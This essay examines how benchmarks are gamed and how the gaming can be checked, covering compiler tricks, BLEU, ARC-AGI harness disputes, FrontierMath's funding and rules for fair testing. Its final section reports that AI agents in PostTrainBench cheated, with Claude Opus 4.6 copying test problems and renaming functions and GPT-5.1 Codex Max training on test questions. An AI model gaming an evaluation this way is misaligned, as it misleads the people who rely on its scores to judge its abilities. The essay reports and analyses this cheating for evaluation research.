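Mashey set out a scale from sensible tuning to dishonesty, and most of his bad examples led to no lasting improvement. Dhrystone, an older benchmark, repeatedly copied the same 30-character string. One compiler padded the string to 32 characters and copied it in four instructions, which raised the score by 30–40% but rarely helped any other program. A Fortran compiler searched the source code for "DONGARRA", the name of the LINPACK benchmark's author, and when it found the name, it produced code prepared for that test.

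Another SPEC program, eqntott, is harder to judge. Compiler writers concentrated on a few of its lines and raised SPEC's score for integer programs by about 20%. One of Mashey's correspondents objected that the trick was a special case of something valuable, because processing many small numbers at once also speeds up image editing. Mashey agreed that a general version would be welcome, but everything he had seen suggested that the compilers recognised eqntott's code very precisely. Intel's version contained a mistake that the benchmark did not expose, because the program could stop early and still print the right answer.

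Nobody could have distinguished blocking from the eqntott trick by SPEC scores alone, because each greatly improved a small part of the suite and did little for the rest. The difference became clear only when people looked at how the compilers worked and tried them on other programs.

Translation has a comparable problem with BLEU, long the standard automatic score, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human one. If the human version is "The minister resigned on Monday", then "The minister resigned on Sunday" gets the day wrong but shares four of its five words and three of its four word pairs. "On Monday the minister stepped down" is correct but shares only four of its six words and two of its five pairs. Developers often adjusted their systems to raise BLEU directly. A few points gained this way may come from copying the usual phrasing and needn't mean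 the translations are more accurate.

Benchmarks can also make a promising method look ordinary. On the MNIST handwriting leaderboard of February 1999, which Barocas and colleagues reproduce, the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best support vector machine 0.8%. On 10,000 test digits, that is a difference of ten errors, less than chance would typically produce between two independent models. Barocas and colleagues say such close results were one reason interest in neural networks declined in the 1990s. The test was too easy and too small to show what the networks could do with more data.

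On the same leaderboard, one network's error fell from 0.95% to 0.8% when its makers also trained it on artificially distorted copies of the digits. Developers still use much the same trick with photographs. For example, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues used randomly cropped and mirrored pictures in their 2026 comparison.

### Why famous cases prove less than they seem to

People retell the story of AlexNet because it succeeded. Suppose 100 contests contribute nothing, but major advances happen to follow five of them for other reasons. If those five become the best known, anyone who writes about only the best-known cases will find an advance after every contest. Adding a few failures helps, but writers also choose those because they are memorable.

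A fairer method is to start with a complete list of methods and count how many were adopted. Wen and colleagues come close to this for optimisers. They list ten that were claimed by their inventors to be 1.4 to 3 times faster than AdamW. Few leading developers had switched by September 2025, and the only notable exception they name is Kimi K2, which uses a variant of Muon. One in ten is a much lower rate than Muon's success alone would suggest. But most of the ten came from ordinary papers, so the count shows how rarely a good reported score leads to adoption, not how often contests succeed.

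Timing offers another clue. In the four AI cases, something close to the winning idea existed years before the contest made it famous:

| Contest | What lasted | Earlier work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech test, 1987 | Statistical recognition | IBM's group, from 1972 | 15 years |
| ImageNet, 2012 | Deep neural networks | A similar network, 1989 | 23 years |
| Netflix Prize, 2006 | Matrix factorisation | Film recommendations, 1998 | 8 years |
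| Training race, 2024 | Muon | Shampoo, 2018 | 6 years |

This suggests that contests do more to identify and improve good ideas than to create them, and so depend on research that had other aims. It also weakens the claim that a field that competes for scores will run out of methods, as long as someone is still paid to develop ideas that don't yet win.

The delays before these methods caught on don't prove that the contests caused their adoption. Neural networks also needed more data and faster processors. The Netflix case is more persuasive because matrix factorisation needed no new kind of machine, but the contest also released far more ratings than most researchers had previously had. Other explanations are least plausible for Muon. The entrants shared their code and timed the old and new optimisers on the same task, so anyone can trace the method from a record to the reports of the companies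 that adopted it.

Nobody can observe how research would have gone without the contests, but researchers could track future cases as they happen instead of relying on memory. They could list every change that set a record in the training race and, a year or two later, check which ones large developers had adopted and whether those changes still helped in independent tests. Comparing them with changes from ordinary papers of the same period would show whether record-setting changes last more often. Developers might adopt these changes only because the race made them famous, so the independent tests would matter more than the number of adopters.

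## ARC-AGI as a test of the question

François Chollet, an AI researcher, tried to design a benchmark that would be linked to research advances from the start, whereas people usually notice such links only afterwards. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles that were meant to be impossible to prepare for, so that a program could do well only by working out new rules as it met them. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and later renamed it ARC-AGI, partly because other benchmarks had similar names, including the unrelated ARC multiple-choice questions. Since 2024 a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, has run a yearly contest on it.

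### The puzzles and the hidden sets

Each puzzle has usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an invented example, every first grid contains several rectangles, and every second grid contains only the largest one, coloured blue. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and has two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different rule and requires only knowledge that children have by about the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%.

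The second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in early 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. Anyone may train on its public training puzzles, most of which come from the first version. Another 120 puzzles are semi-private. ARC Prize uses them for the leaderboard during the contest and has sent them to commercial models over the internet, so they could leak. The final 120 puzzles are private and decide the contest. Contest entries run without internet access. If a system solves a quarter of the private puzzles, the standard error of its score is about four percentage points.

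### Searching for a program

Early solvers treated each puzzle as a search for a program. A person wrote a set of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or cutting out its largest shape, and the computer tried combinations until one worked on all the example pairs. With 100 operations there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones, so the search soon becomes unmanageable as programs get longer.

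*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes a recent solver of this type that performs about as well as icecuber, the best-known older one. On the first version of ARC-AGI, it solved 219 of the 400 training puzzles but only 110 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, with up to 64 minutes for each. One possible reason for the gap is that people choose the operations after studying the training puzzles.

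Operations written for coloured grids are of little use elsewhere, but the search method may be more general. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver without neural networks that looks for short programs consistent with the examples. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. They then adapted it to recover known differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. This shows that the method can work outside puzzles, though so far only its developers have made it do so.

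### Letting a language model write the programs

In 2024 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the hand-written operations with a language model. Its June post, cited in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), reported a score of 50% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model wrote thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, and Redwood kept those that worked on the examples. Without this method GPT-4o had scored only 5%, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the real gain could have been smaller.

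The method works because checking a program is much easier than writing one. If each program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 2,000 is right is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The same approach suits any task with a quick and reliable check, including much of programming and mathematics. It is less useful for writing an essay, because no program can identify the right one among 2,000 drafts.

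### Training on each puzzle

Test-time training goes further and changes the model for each puzzle. The program takes the example pairs and makes new ones by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. Rotation and reflection alone turn three pairs into 24. The program trains the model briefly on these pairs before answering.

The method produced the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 contests. During the 2024 contest, the best score on the original puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). ARC Prize also reported that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI. The 2025 winner, NVARC, built on the published code of the 2024 winner, the ARChitects, and added large amounts of artificial training data. Donoho credits this kind of copying for the speed of AI research.

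Test-time training spread quickly among the contestants, but there is less evidence of its use outside the contest. It requires a few solved examples of the exact task, which come with every ARC-AGI puzzle but not with most chatbot requests. Of the methods that did well on these puzzles, it remains the closest to a specialised contest technique.

### OpenAI's o3

The largest jump of 2024 came from outside the contest. In December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. There were 100 of those puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), so each score has a standard error of about three or four points. This is far smaller than o3's lead over GPT-4o, which scored 5%.

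OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The organisers publish them for that purpose, so OpenAI broke no rule, but this was still training on the test task. OpenAI said the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data and it had done no other work aimed at ARC-AGI. When ARC Prize announced the result, it had not yet tested a version without this training, so nobody could say how much the puzzles had helped.

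o3 was certainly more than a puzzle trick. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Chollet and colleagues note that such models went on to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a world programming contest. But OpenAI had developed the method for general use, and it then turned out to work on ARC-AGI. The benchmark helped people recognise the advance, which is different from causing it.

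### Refinement loops and the 2025 contest

Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the defining theme of 2025. In this loop, a system proposes a solution, tests it on the example pairs, and uses the errors to revise it, repeating until it fits every example. Two entrants, Berman and Pang, each built a loop that develops better programs from earlier ones. Berman's system writes its programs as plain English instructions, while Pang's writes them in Python and saves useful pieces of code for later puzzles.

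The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. NVARC won with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53%. Commercial models did better but cost more, as these figures from ARC Prize (2025) show:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop | 54% | $31 |

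The loop in the last row, from a company called Poetiq, added 23 points to Gemini's score and multiplied the cost per puzzle by 38.

Contestants scored somewhat lower on the private puzzles. MindsAI fell from 15.42% to 12.64%, and Guillermo Barbadillo from 11.94% to 6.53%. The earlier figures are from ARC Prize's list of high scores, which presumably come from the semi-private leaderboard. Luck could explain both drops, since each set had only 120 puzzles and there were many entries to choose from.

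The Tiny Recursive Model, which won first prize for best paper, scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second with only 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the numbers, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times.

The recursion may not be the main reason for its success. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports nearly the same score from an ordinary small transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Both systems learn from the example pairs of the puzzles they have to solve. A network this small can't have succeeded by memorizing the internet, so the result is a real finding about how much a program can learn from a few examples, though it doesn't yet provide a method for tasks other than puzzles.

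There is a better case that refinement loops are useful outside ARC-AGI. The Decoder connects the scaffolding that succeeded on ARC-AGI-2 with two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Chollet and colleagues cite the physicist Steve Hsu, who used such a loop to obtain a new result in quantum physics. But programmers have always tested and revised their code, and toolmakers didn't need ARC-AGI to think of automating that. Chollet and colleagues also say that the loops they had seen for ARC-AGI were still specific to it.

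### Overfitting on knowledge

By the end of 2025 the organisers suspected that models were solving the puzzles partly in an unintended way. A private test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but ARC Prize argues that a model can still gain an unearned advantage if the public and private puzzles are very similar and its training included a lot of public ARC-AGI material. It calls this overfitting on knowledge, which is a form of training on the test task.

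The published evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as tables of digits, in a prompt that mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Gemini nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" and identified 6 as magenta, which matches the colours ARC-AGI uses when it shows the grids to people. Gemini must have learned this colour code outside the prompt, and ARC Prize concludes that ARC-AGI data is "well represented" in the model.

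That is convincing evidence that Gemini recognised the format, but it doesn't show that recognising it raised Gemini's score. Thousands of people have discussed these puzzles online, so any model trained on the web would probably learn the colours. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate and is "not precisely sure how much" the exposure helped. It also says that reasoning models have made real progress and can adapt to less familiar tasks.

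Researchers could measure the effect by disguising the format, as Chen and colleagues did with SWE-bench. They could replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols, which would leave every rule intact, and see how far each model's score fell. A large fall would mean the model relied on its familiarity with ARC-AGI. Even if the score fell only slightly, the model might still have an advantage from having learned which kinds of rule the puzzle makers like. Vakde remarks that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles.

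### The ARC-AGI-3 harness dispute

ARC Prize responded with a new format. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced hundreds of small games, made by human designers, that come without instructions, rules or a stated goal. An agent has to work out by trial and error how each game works and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%.

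By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the 25 public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of these low scores to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

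OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One kept the model's reasoning between actions, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison is weakened because Opus 5's score appears to come from the semi-private games, on which Sol had scored lower. If Sol's scores on the two sets of games kept the same ratio with the new settings, 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. OpenAI's claim about the harness is much better supported than any claim about which model was ahead.

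Others scored much higher on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Schema scored 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers replayed any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher score. Some of the result may therefore be luck, but luck can't explain a rise from 13% to 95%. A more serious doubt is that anyone can study the 25 public games while designing a harness.

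In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided the tester reports them and their cost. He accepted that this could make comparisons between companies less equal. The Decoder reads the reply as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

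ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" uses the company's own way of preserving reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, shows how much this matters on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
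|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |

With the adapter, the model did far better and cost less, and telling it to think harder made almost no difference. Since these games were not public, the result can't have come from fitting a harness to the public ones. OpenAI was right that the July score had measured the harness as much as the model.

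Neither harness gives a definitive score. The adapter score is closer to what customers will experience, because they get the model's memory when they buy access to it. The standard harness makes it easier to compare models under the same conditions, but a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning will do worse when it has to work from notes. ARC Prize, which announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3, also has its own interests to manage. It has appointed an academic panel to audit its testing.

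### The 2026 results

On 4 December 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the target it had set for its grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the grand prize for that benchmark remains unclaimed. Together, the two contests drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams.

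The standard error of Chen's score is about 2.6 points, so luck explains little of the rise from 24.03% a year earlier. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the private puzzles stay hidden and the programs run offline. Similarity between the public and private puzzles may still have raised the score.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system and reports scores of 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. The system starts from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several agents separately write and test programs, and another agent inspects their work and revises the answers. This approach combines the program writing of 2024 with the refinement loops of 2025.

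Much of Frieder's effort went into making the model fit the contest's hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights would take 352 gigabytes, while the four graphics cards allowed for ARC-AGI-2 hold 96. Frieder removed some parts of the model, stored others at three bits per parameter and retrained it to recover the lost accuracy. One entry in each contest also used further training on records of the agents' own attempts. Frieder concludes that the performance came from many complementary choices rather than any single component.

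Compression of this kind is useful to anyone who wants to run a large model cheaply. The memory system in Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agents is useful too. The agents record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which remain available when the model runs out of room for earlier text. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the contest's paper prize, let a model use code to search its complete history. OpenAI's two settings also addressed the problem of limited memory. These results give good reason to think that memory was holding agents back on long tasks in general, not only in these games.

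### Which view the record favours

ARC-AGI gives the defenders of competition some good evidence. The contest requires entrants to publish their solutions before they receive official private scores, and entrants have built on one another's work. NVARC built on the ARChitects' work, and Case and Danger combined NVARC's solver with their own. The score on the private puzzles almost quadrupled in a year. But the contestants also had much better models to start from, and the companies that made those models weren't competing for this prize. Until someone runs the 2025 methods on a 2026 model and the 2026 methods on a 2025 model, it will be unclear how much of the gain came from the contest.

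The critics' case has less support here than on Chatbot Arena or SWE-bench. Models had seen a great deal of ARC-AGI material, and the harness could change a score by dozens of points, but hidden puzzles kept the main result from being an illusion. The critics can fairly say that the benchmark failed at its original purpose, which was to require an advance. In December 2025 the organisers themselves judged that closing the remaining accuracy gap on these puzzles was mainly engineering, and that only the efficiency gap still needed new ideas. Frieder's account, a year later, fits that judgement.

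Koyejo's view fits the record best. ARC-AGI worked well as a guide for research. Scores rose from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and in 2026 the benchmark drew attention to agents' weak memory. But it would have been useless for certifying models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. A buyer could not tell from any of these scores whether to trust one of these models with real work.

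However, ARC-AGI needed constant revision to keep guiding research. Chollet's team replaced the puzzles in 2025 and the whole format in 2026, and it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas. Few benchmark organisers revise their tests this often or hide them so carefully, so ARC-AGI shows what gaming a benchmark can lead to under unusually good conditions.

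## Rules that make gaming harder or more useful

Kaggle's competitions drew thousands of submissions with little sign of overfitting. Problems were much worse at Chatbot Arena, which let developers withhold the scores of weaker variants, and at SWE-bench, whose tasks and solutions were on the internet. Developers competed hard in all three, so much of the harm probably came from how organisers ran the tests. If better rules can prevent it, defenders and critics of benchmarks disagree less about measurement than they seem to. Such rules do less about the critics' other complaint, that benchmarks draw a whole field toward the same few tasks, because that can happen even when a contest is fair.

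### Six rules and their costs

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden final test | Memorising or tuning to the answers | Outsiders can't check the questions | A company can store the questions when its model takes the test |
| Submission limit | Learning the test from past scores | Honest teams get less feedback | Teams open extra accounts, as Baidu's did |
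| Fresh tasks | Training on the questions beforehand | Constant work, and scores that are hard to compare over time | New tasks resemble old ones |
| Disclosure of every variant | Presenting a lucky score as typical | Developers reveal unreleased work | Developers also test where nobody keeps a record |
| Open-source condition for prizes | Winning with a method nobody can examine | Companies with secret models stay away | Others may be unable to afford to run the code |
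| Audit trail | Hiding known flaws behind one number | Expert reviewers' time | Readers ignore it |

Disclosing variants lets readers allow for luck, though it doesn't stop a developer from testing many of them. Someone who knows that Meta tried 27 variants on Chatbot Arena can subtract from its best score the roughly 13 points that chance might add. RULER can't make that correction from published entries alone. Disclosure works only where variants pass through the organiser, because a developer who downloads a public benchmark can test a thousand variants privately.

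New tasks stop models from reproducing memorized answers, but a model trained on similar tasks still has an advantage. Giving every model the same training on such tasks before the test is a better way to address that advantage.

### Audit trails

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "No leaderboard without an audit trail." Under this norm, anyone who publishes a score should also report how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did about leaks and how uncertain the score is. The publisher should also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

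OpenAI published the findings of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else could recalculate scores on the sound tasks. Developers also know about some of the problems when they publish scores. In April 2026, OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score and noted that laboratories had found evidence of memorisation.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its own "Expert-SWE" test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the test's composition. Even knowing the number of tasks would help readers judge the gain. If the test has 200 tasks and the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, almost as large as the gain. With 2,000 tasks, it would be about 1.4 points, and the gain would be convincing.

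An audit trail informs readers but doesn't prevent gaming, so it helps only if buyers and journalists read it. Producing one takes less and less human work, though, because AI agents can now do much of the checking.

### Competitions as a guard against leakage

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that time-limited competitions are the best available protection against leaks. They say traditional tests used examples from the same source as the training data, whereas users of language models want to know how a model handles tasks unlike any it has seen. A task can test this only the first time a model sees it.

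Sculley and colleagues advise treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. By this standard, even a private benchmark is compromised once its owner tests a commercial model over the internet. Nobody can then repeat the evaluation under the original conditions. They accept this loss and prioritize robustness over reproducibility. In a competition, thousands of teams attempt a new task at the same time, so their results remain comparable. Kaggle can also run the entries on its own servers without network access.

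Contests are hardest to game when the answers don't exist yet. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of certain proteins before laboratories had discovered them, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize freeze coding systems for three months, then test them on software problems that people reported in the meantime.

Competitions can also make the effort more useful. Kaggle encourages and often requires entrants to share their code, which lets other teams check whether a method is a trick, though it doesn't stop anyone from using one. Its main competitions had a median of 1,400 forum messages each in the year before the paper. In the OpenVaccine contest, entrants improved predictions of how quickly mRNA vaccines break down by 25% within four weeks. The organisers then confirmed that the methods worked on much longer RNA molecules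 than those in the contest data.

Kaggle's history shows how hard leaks are to prevent. In a contest to detect artificial "alien" signals in radio recordings, the organisers generated the signals at a lower numerical precision than the background. This changed the averages slightly, but enough to reveal the answers. In an earthquake contest, some teams found a research paper that described the test data. Sculley and colleagues reply that so many competitors look for leaks that someone soon finds and reports them.

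Offline contests also exclude the models people most want to compare, unless the models' owners hand over the weights, which is why ARC Prize needs its semi-private set.

Deadlines may also end a contest before better methods are found. Sculley and colleagues consider this a small loss because combining the entries rarely improves much on the winner. But this shows only that the entrants had exhausted the methods available to them. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, the best private score rose from 24% when the 2025 contest ended to 91% a year later. Kaggle, a competition business owned by Google, also has an interest in the argument, as the paper acknowledges.

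### Why a hidden test might broaden training

Besides preventing cheating, hiding the tasks may encourage a developer to train for more kinds of task. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses a game in which hiding them has this effect.

In the game, there is a complete list of tasks that matter to society, each weighted by importance. A model's social value is its weighted average score on the whole list. The evaluator and the developer each know only part of the list. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score them. The developer then builds the model with the highest expected score, and the evaluator tests it.

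Suppose mathematics, coding and Swahili matter equally, but the evaluator has no Swahili task. If the evaluator publishes its fixed test, the developer has no reason to work on Swahili. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule for a fixed, published test can guarantee the best model when the test leaves out a skill that matters.

If the evaluator keeps its tasks secret and draws one at random, the developer prepares for everything it thinks might come up. If it believes there could be a Swahili task, it works on Swahili, even though no such task exists. The evaluator benefits because the developer overestimates what the test covers.

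How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss in social value is at most

4B × TV.

B is the largest difference between two models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the gaps between the developer's probabilities and society's weights. If the developer expects mathematics or coding with 40% probability each and Swahili with 20%, TV is about 0.13 and the loss is at most 0.53B. Because the loss can never exceed B, the guarantee is useful only when TV is below 0.25. A developer who rules out Swahili and considers the other two equally likely has a TV of 0.33, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful.

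Repeated testing weakens the effect because the developer learns which tasks come up. If the evaluator shows k tasks per round from a list of N, the limit on the loss after t rounds is proportional to kt/(kt + N). With 400 tasks on the list, this fraction reaches one-fifth after 25 rounds of four tasks or about three rounds of 32. Showing fewer tasks per round slows the increase, but scores based on four tasks are about three times as noisy as scores based on 32. The increase is another reason to limit submissions, even if nobody is overfitting to particular questions.

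The evaluator can recover by looking for what its test omits, for instance in users' complaints, and adding it. In a simulation based on 400 MMLU-Pro questions, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds if the evaluator never did this, but rose and then fell if it did. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is "exactly where many benchmarks sit by default".

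The theory assumes that the developer acts rationally on beliefs that outsiders can't easily measure. It also assumes that every gain on a task is a real improvement, so it leaves out gains from memorising answers or exploiting the scorer. The simulations didn't involve real companies. A company may already suspect that a secret test is mostly mathematics and code, in which case secrecy would do little to broaden its training.

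### Private questions and public design

The model also assumes an evaluator who wants what is best for society. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by much the same group (Truong, Wang and colleagues), discusses what happens without that assumption. It proposes keeping a benchmark's content secret, including the questions, answers and scoring details, while publishing its design, which covers the ability the test should measure and the evidence that it does so.

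The main precedent for AI tests with secret questions is the SAT, the American university admission test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests need stricter protection because a company can record every prompt its model receives, while a student remembers only a few questions.

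Truong and colleagues base the proposal on case studies and other researchers' theory, and did not run a trial of it. They would also hide the formula that combines answers into a score, because developers can optimise for a known formula. But readers need the formula to check a ranking, so hiding it would lose some of the trust that a public design should create. Secrecy can also favour large developers. The paper cites research in which participants who pooled their results could work out a hidden scoring rule, while others had less information to learn from. A developer with many private variants has a similar advantage.

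### FrontierMath and the owners of secret tests

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows why secrecy alone is not enough to make people trust a benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on it. Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. In January 2025, after a contractor complained publicly, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI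 was involved. The contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, says that most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. None of these accounts contains evidence that it trained on them. But a developer with the answers can compare versions of a model on the problems and keep the best, which a promise not to train doesn't clearly rule out. A check that uses 50 problems can detect only large effects. If a model scores 25% on them, the standard error is about six points, so the check could easily miss a ten-point inflation on the other problems.

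Mistakes can also survive in secret problems, since outsiders can't report errors in what they can't read. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Only 12 of the current 338 problems are public. But many of the errors probably arose because the problems are hard, and Epoch had previously found a mistake in a public problem too.

Other owners of hidden tests also have financial ties to AI developers. Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, also supplies developers with training data. ARC Prize, which AI laboratories help to fund, says their donations don't affect scores. NIST, the American standards agency, has no commercial stake in the results of its tests. It tests face-recognition software on secret images and publishes detailed reports, including differences between demographic groups. Before anyone announces a score,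 organisers who can't be that independent can at least disclose who paid for the test, who owns it and who can read the answers. Epoch has promised to do this in future.

### Asking what would maximise the score

Benchmark designers can prevent some gaming before anyone competes. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 advises them to ask how someone would get the highest possible score, because competitors will eventually find the easiest way. In one experiment the post describes, a simple program answered many multiple-choice questions correctly using only the answer options.

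The post also warns against making a benchmark look hard by removing every question that a current model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, its mistakes are random, and the designer keeps only the questions it missed. That model scores 0% at launch, but an equally good new model would score 70%. Real models share many mistakes, so the jump would be smaller, but some of it would still not reflect any improvement in ability.

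*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this advice. To measure how far AI can automate AI research, the researchers gave AI agents a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. Each agent had to train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the model developers' own finished versions.

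Teaching the model the expected format is an easy way to gain points. Rank and colleagues found that the base models reached 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few solved examples and left out the usual chat format. That gain is about two-thirds of the best agent's improvement.

To go further, an agent could use reinforcement learning, but ten hours on one processor is very little time for it. It is easier to download answers written by a stronger model and train on them, which is called distillation. shash42 reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two best agents at the time, did this in most runs. Distillation is a legitimate way to improve a small model, but a company that already has the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an AI could improve the best AI systems. Rank and colleagues had expected that further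 gains would probably require distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

Agents can also train a model to specialise in one task. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on calling software functions, against 67% for Google's own version, which has to do many other things as well. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a later test with a different base model, in which an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% on this task, against 84.0% for the official version, but only 36.5% overall, against 44.8%.

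Predictably, some agents also cheated. An AI judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, 12 of them in 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent. In one case Opus copied test problems and renamed the functions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test questions that their publisher had labeled "train". Soofi S's developers made the same mistake.

A run that the judge flags receives the base model's score, which may be too mild a penalty. Suppose an honest run would score 25%, a cheating run 60% and the base model 7.5%. Cheating would then score higher on average than honesty if the judge caught fewer than two-thirds of cheating runs.

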